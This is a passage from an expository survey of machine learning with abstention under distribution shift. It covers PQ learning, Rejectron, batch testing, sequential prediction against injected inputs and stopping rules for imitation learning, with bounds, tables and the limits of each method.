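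A few errors remain possible because the tests leave a small gap around 0.5 grams, between the highest dose that failed and the lowest that worked. The gap hardly matters if the target doses are spread out, but they might all fall inside it. In general, an adversary who finds a single misclassified input can send thousands of copies of it. Each copy looks ordinary, so a rule that judges inputs one at a time would miss the attack. The learner therefore needs both the option to abstain and the chance to see the unlabelled target inputs together.

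### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this into a general theory called PQ learning, after the letters *P* and *Q* for the source and target distributions. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It must produce a classifier and a rule for abstaining such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of target inputs answered wrongly + share of source inputs declined ≤ ε

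Each condition is easy to meet alone, by declining everything or by answering everything. The limit on abstention applies to source inputs because no learner can promise to answer most target inputs, which may all be unlike the training data. It still implies a limit for the target:

target abstention rate ≤ source abstention rate + total variation distance between the inputs

In the dose example the distance is 0.3, so a learner that declines 1% of source doses declines at most 31% of target doses.

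The error condition is weaker than a limit on selective risk, because it counts errors as a share of all target inputs. If errors make up 3% of the target inputs but the model answers only 10% of them, its selective risk is 30%.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, abstains where classifiers that fit the training data disagree:

1. Choose a classifier *h* from the class that makes no errors on the *n* labelled source examples.
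2. Search the class for another classifier *c* that agrees with *h* on every source example and disagrees with it on as many of the still-answered target inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target inputs, abstain wherever *c* and *h* differ, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

With ε = 5% in the dose example, *h* might predict success from 0.5 to 1 gram. An interval with no upper limit fits the tests equally well but differs from *h* on 30% of target doses, so the learner abstains above 1 gram. It then abstains in part of the gap around 0.5 grams only if more than 5% of the target doses lie there.

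The limit on errors holds because the true rule belongs to the class and agrees with every source label, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If *h* were wrong on more than ε of the answered target inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on that many, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The limit on source abstentions holds because the algorithm never abstains on a training input, and the region of abstention is simple enough that new source inputs rarely fall in it. The region is simple because each round removes more than ε of the target inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

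Step 3 needs the tolerance ε because abstaining wherever the training data leave a label undetermined can mean declining every input, even without a shift, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*. Suppose the class contains rules that are each positive on at most one point, and all the training labels are negative. Then any unseen input could be the positive one. Rejectron would still answer a batch of distinct inputs, since each rival rule differs from *h* on only one of them, but it would decline an input that made up a tenth of the batch.

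### How many examples the guarantee needs

The guarantee depends on the complexity of the class, measured by its VC dimension *d*. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold can make a drug work at the lower of two doses and fail at the higher. It is 2 for intervals. With *n* source examples and *n* target inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron declines at most a share ε\* of source inputs and errs on at most 2ε\* of target inputs, where

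ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

For intervals, with *n* = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the limits are 13% for source abstentions and 26% for target errors. With a million examples, they fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. Without a shift, the error of a learner that answers everything shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. PQ learning cannot improve on the slower rate of √(*d*/*n*), however many extra unlabelled inputs it has.

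A fixed price for abstaining removes this penalty. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs *c*, as in Chow's rule, Kalai and Kanade choose the abstentions that minimise the worst possible cost over all rules that fit the training labels. They proved that

expected cost per target input ≤ *c* × total variation distance + 2*d* log₂(3*n*) / *n*

With *c* = 0.1, a distance of 0.3 and 10,000 examples, this gives 0.036 for intervals. For a model that always answers, the total variation bound allows the error rate to rise by 0.3 at the same distance. Allowing the model to abstain multiplies that 0.3 by *c*, the loss for each abstention.

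Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small test on handwritten letters. Half of the test set was near-copies of one misclassified picture for each letter. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain on individual inputs, misclassified these instead of abstaining. Goldwasser and colleagues' simplest method trained a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and abstained on those that looked like target inputs. It made few errors and rarely abstained on source inputs.

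That shortcut can fail in principle. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), also by Kalai and Kanade, gives an example in which the source inputs are two points, north and south of a centre, and the target adds two more, east and west. The rules are straight lines through the centre, with one label on each side. The source labels don't determine the labels of east and west, so the learner should abstain on those points. But every line through the centre separates opposite points, so none puts north and south on one side and east and west on the other. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first divides the inputs by the model's predicted label. Each half then contains one source point and one new point, which a line can separate.

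### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

These results bound the number of examples needed, but the computation can still be impractical. Rejectron's second step requires finding the rule in a class that makes the fewest errors on an arbitrary labelled dataset, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. Kalai and Kanade showed that a somewhat weaker learner is enough for PQ learning, one that tolerates errors in one of the two labels. Even this is probably too hard to do efficiently for conjunctions (rules of the form "yes if all of these features are present"), because an efficient PQ learner for them would solve a problem that has been open for decades.

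In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for faster algorithms by having the learner accept or reject the whole target batch instead of deciding on each input separately. If it accepts, its classifier must have an error rate of at most ε on the target distribution. It must accept with high probability when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, but it may reject when the distributions differ, even if the difference is harmless.

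Their main method compares moments, the averages of products of features:

1. For every product of up to *k* features, compare its average over the target inputs with its average under the source distribution.
2. Reject the batch if any pair of averages differs noticeably.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree *k* to the labelled source data and predict from its sign.

With *k* = 2, this compares means, variances and correlations. It works for rules that lie between two polynomials of degree *k* that are close together on source data. The squared gap between the two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough moments match, the gap is small on the target too. With 100 features, the number of averages grows from 5,150 for *k* = 2 to about 4.6 million for *k* = 4.

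The table gives the running times that Klivans and colleagues proved for *p* features. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. In a monotone rule, switching a feature on never turns a "yes" into a "no".

| Class of rules | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers with a cut-off of zero | Log-concave, a family that includes the normal distribution | Polynomial in *p* and 1/ε |
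| Linear classifiers, labels without noise | Normal | *p* to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| Linear classifiers, labels with noise | Normal, or random yes-or-no features | *p* to a power of order 1/ε² |
| Decision trees of size *s* | Random yes-or-no features | *p* to a power of order log(*s*/ε) |
| Monotone rules | Random yes-or-no features | At least exponential in *p* |

In the third row, a target error of 10% means an exponent of order 100, which is far too large to be practical. For monotone rules, certifying a batch can be much harder than ordinary learning, which takes time roughly exponential in √*p*.

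The fast algorithms all rely on source inputs with a convenient distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proved that this is necessary. Without assumptions about the source, an efficient learner that accepts or rejects whole batches can be converted into an efficient PQ learner. If the batch learner accepts, the PQ learner answers everything. If the batch learner tends to reject, it can distinguish a batch of *m* target inputs from a batch of *m* source inputs. Swapping the inputs one at a time shows that some single swap changes its chance of accepting by at least 1/*m* of the total difference. This gives a weak test of whether a single input came from the target or the source. The PQ learner combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and abstains in those that contain almost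 only target inputs.

Judging whole batches is therefore no easier in general, and an efficient method is unlikely to exist even for linear classifiers. The same paper gives an efficient method for linear classifiers if the learner can, before seeing the target, request the label of any input it constructs. This could be more practical with a simulator than in a hospital, where there is no real patient to diagnose for a constructed input.

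PQ learning has also become faster for convenient source distributions. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete efficient algorithms for basic classes such as linear classifiers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this to more classes. Among inputs that the model gives the same label, its method repeatedly looks for a polynomial whose average is much larger over the target inputs than over the source inputs, then abstains on the inputs where that polynomial is largest. For classifiers that answer "yes" if any of *s* conjunctions holds, the exponent of *p* in the running time fell from about √*s* to order log²*s*.

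### Injected inputs in a stream

Many systems have to answer each input before the next one arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model of this problem. Each input is either a clean draw from a fixed distribution or an injected input chosen by an adversary, and the learner never finds out which. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the true label, which is correct even for injected inputs. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention does so only if the input was clean.

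If every input were injected and the learner had to answer, even thresholds would be impossible to learn. An adversary could always present the midpoint of the remaining gap between negative and positive inputs, and a learner with predictable answers could be wrong every time. Now suppose the learner can abstain and knows that the cut-off lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It abstains on an input of 0.5 but answers "negative" on an input of 0.41, since nearly all the possible cut-offs are higher. If that answer is wrong, the cut-off lies between 0.40 and 0.41, so one mistake shrinks the gap to a twentieth of its width. Clean inputs rarely fall in a narrow gap, so the learner rarely abstains on them.

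*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when the learner does not know the clean distribution. Over *T* rounds, it allows about *T*^(3/4) mistakes and about as many abstentions on clean inputs. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) improved the tradeoff to order *T*^α mistakes and *d* × *T*^(1−α) clean abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. It also proved that no learner can do better for every class, apart from constant factors.

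If the learner knows the clean distribution, the limits are *d* × ln(1 + *T*) / ln(4/3) mistakes and an average of two abstentions on clean inputs. The table applies these results to a million rounds. For an unknown distribution, it shows only the growth with *T* and omits constants, logarithms and factors of *d*.

| Clean distribution | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 48 × *d* | 2 |
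| Unknown, α = 1/4 | 32 | 32,000 |
| Unknown, α = 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unknown, February result | 32,000 | 32,000 |

Knowing what clean inputs look like is thus worth a great deal. None of the limits depends on how many inputs the adversary injects.

The results for an unknown distribution assume that the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees only for certain classes of classifiers. For linear classifiers with *p* features, the limit on mistakes includes a term of order *p*⁵ log⁵*T*. With two features and a million rounds, that expression is about 16 million, which is more than the number of rounds, so the guarantee is uninformative at this scale.

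### Stopping an imitator in time

A system that acts, such as a self-driving car, can also affect which inputs it receives next. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extended PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions by copying an expert. The learner is given the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in a new environment that responds differently to actions. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows what drivers saw but not how they steered. The learner must stop only rarely in the training environment, and in the new one it must do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

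Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it with a small set of "validators", other policies that also fit them. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently. The number of validators does not depend on how long the task lasts. For policies that choose actions at random, a single disagreement means little, so the algorithm adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a set limit.

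Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version on five simulated tasks, with 30 demonstrations each. When the program stopped, the expert took over. The table shows what share of the performance gap between the copied policy and the expert the handover closed.

| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Stopped in training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% of episodes |
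| Crazy Climber | Harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of their torque | 51% | 1.6% |

A program that handed over immediately in the new environment would close the whole gap, so these figures do not measure how much useful work the method did before stopping. Two simpler rules did about as well in every task except Pendulum. One stopped when enough of the trained policies disagreed, and the other used randomly chosen validators. The method closed only 11% to 14% of the gap under milder changes to BipedalWalker, and none of it after a single shove at the start, because the later situations resembled the training ones.

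The theory gives little support for these numbers. Even with only 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, the paper's simplified bound doesn't apply until there are about 290 demonstrations.

### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees depend on choosing a class that contains the true rule, and the unlabelled inputs cannot be used to check that choice. If the class contains only threshold rules but the drug stops working at 1.2 grams, the learner will confidently predict success at 2 grams. A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it leaves more labels undetermined, so the learner abstains more.

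The rule must also stay the same, so PQ learning offers no protection against concept shift. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a detector of illegal images, which would lose its guarantee if the law changed.

Noise also weakens the results. If each label is flipped at random with a probability safely below one half, Rejectron can compensate by using many more source examples. The problem is harder when no rule in the class fits perfectly. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule errs on up to 2% of both source and target examples, no learner can guarantee both fewer than 5% target errors and fewer than 5% source abstentions. A sharper analysis by Chandrasekaran and colleagues still limits target errors only to about 21% when the best rule errs on 1% of both source and target examples and the learner may abstain on 10% of source inputs.

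A model can also abstain mostly on people who are under-represented in its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues say it is then better to collect more representative data, even if that costs more.

Researchers have hardly used these algorithms on large networks, and the bounds would be largely uninformative for them. A large network can often fit any labels on its *n* training examples. Its VC dimension is then at least *n*, so Rejectron's error bound exceeds 100%. Such a network could also label almost any unfamiliar cluster of inputs either way, so an exact version of the algorithm would abstain on nearly all such inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, which also looks for disagreement on new data, avoids this problem by searching only linear classifiers.
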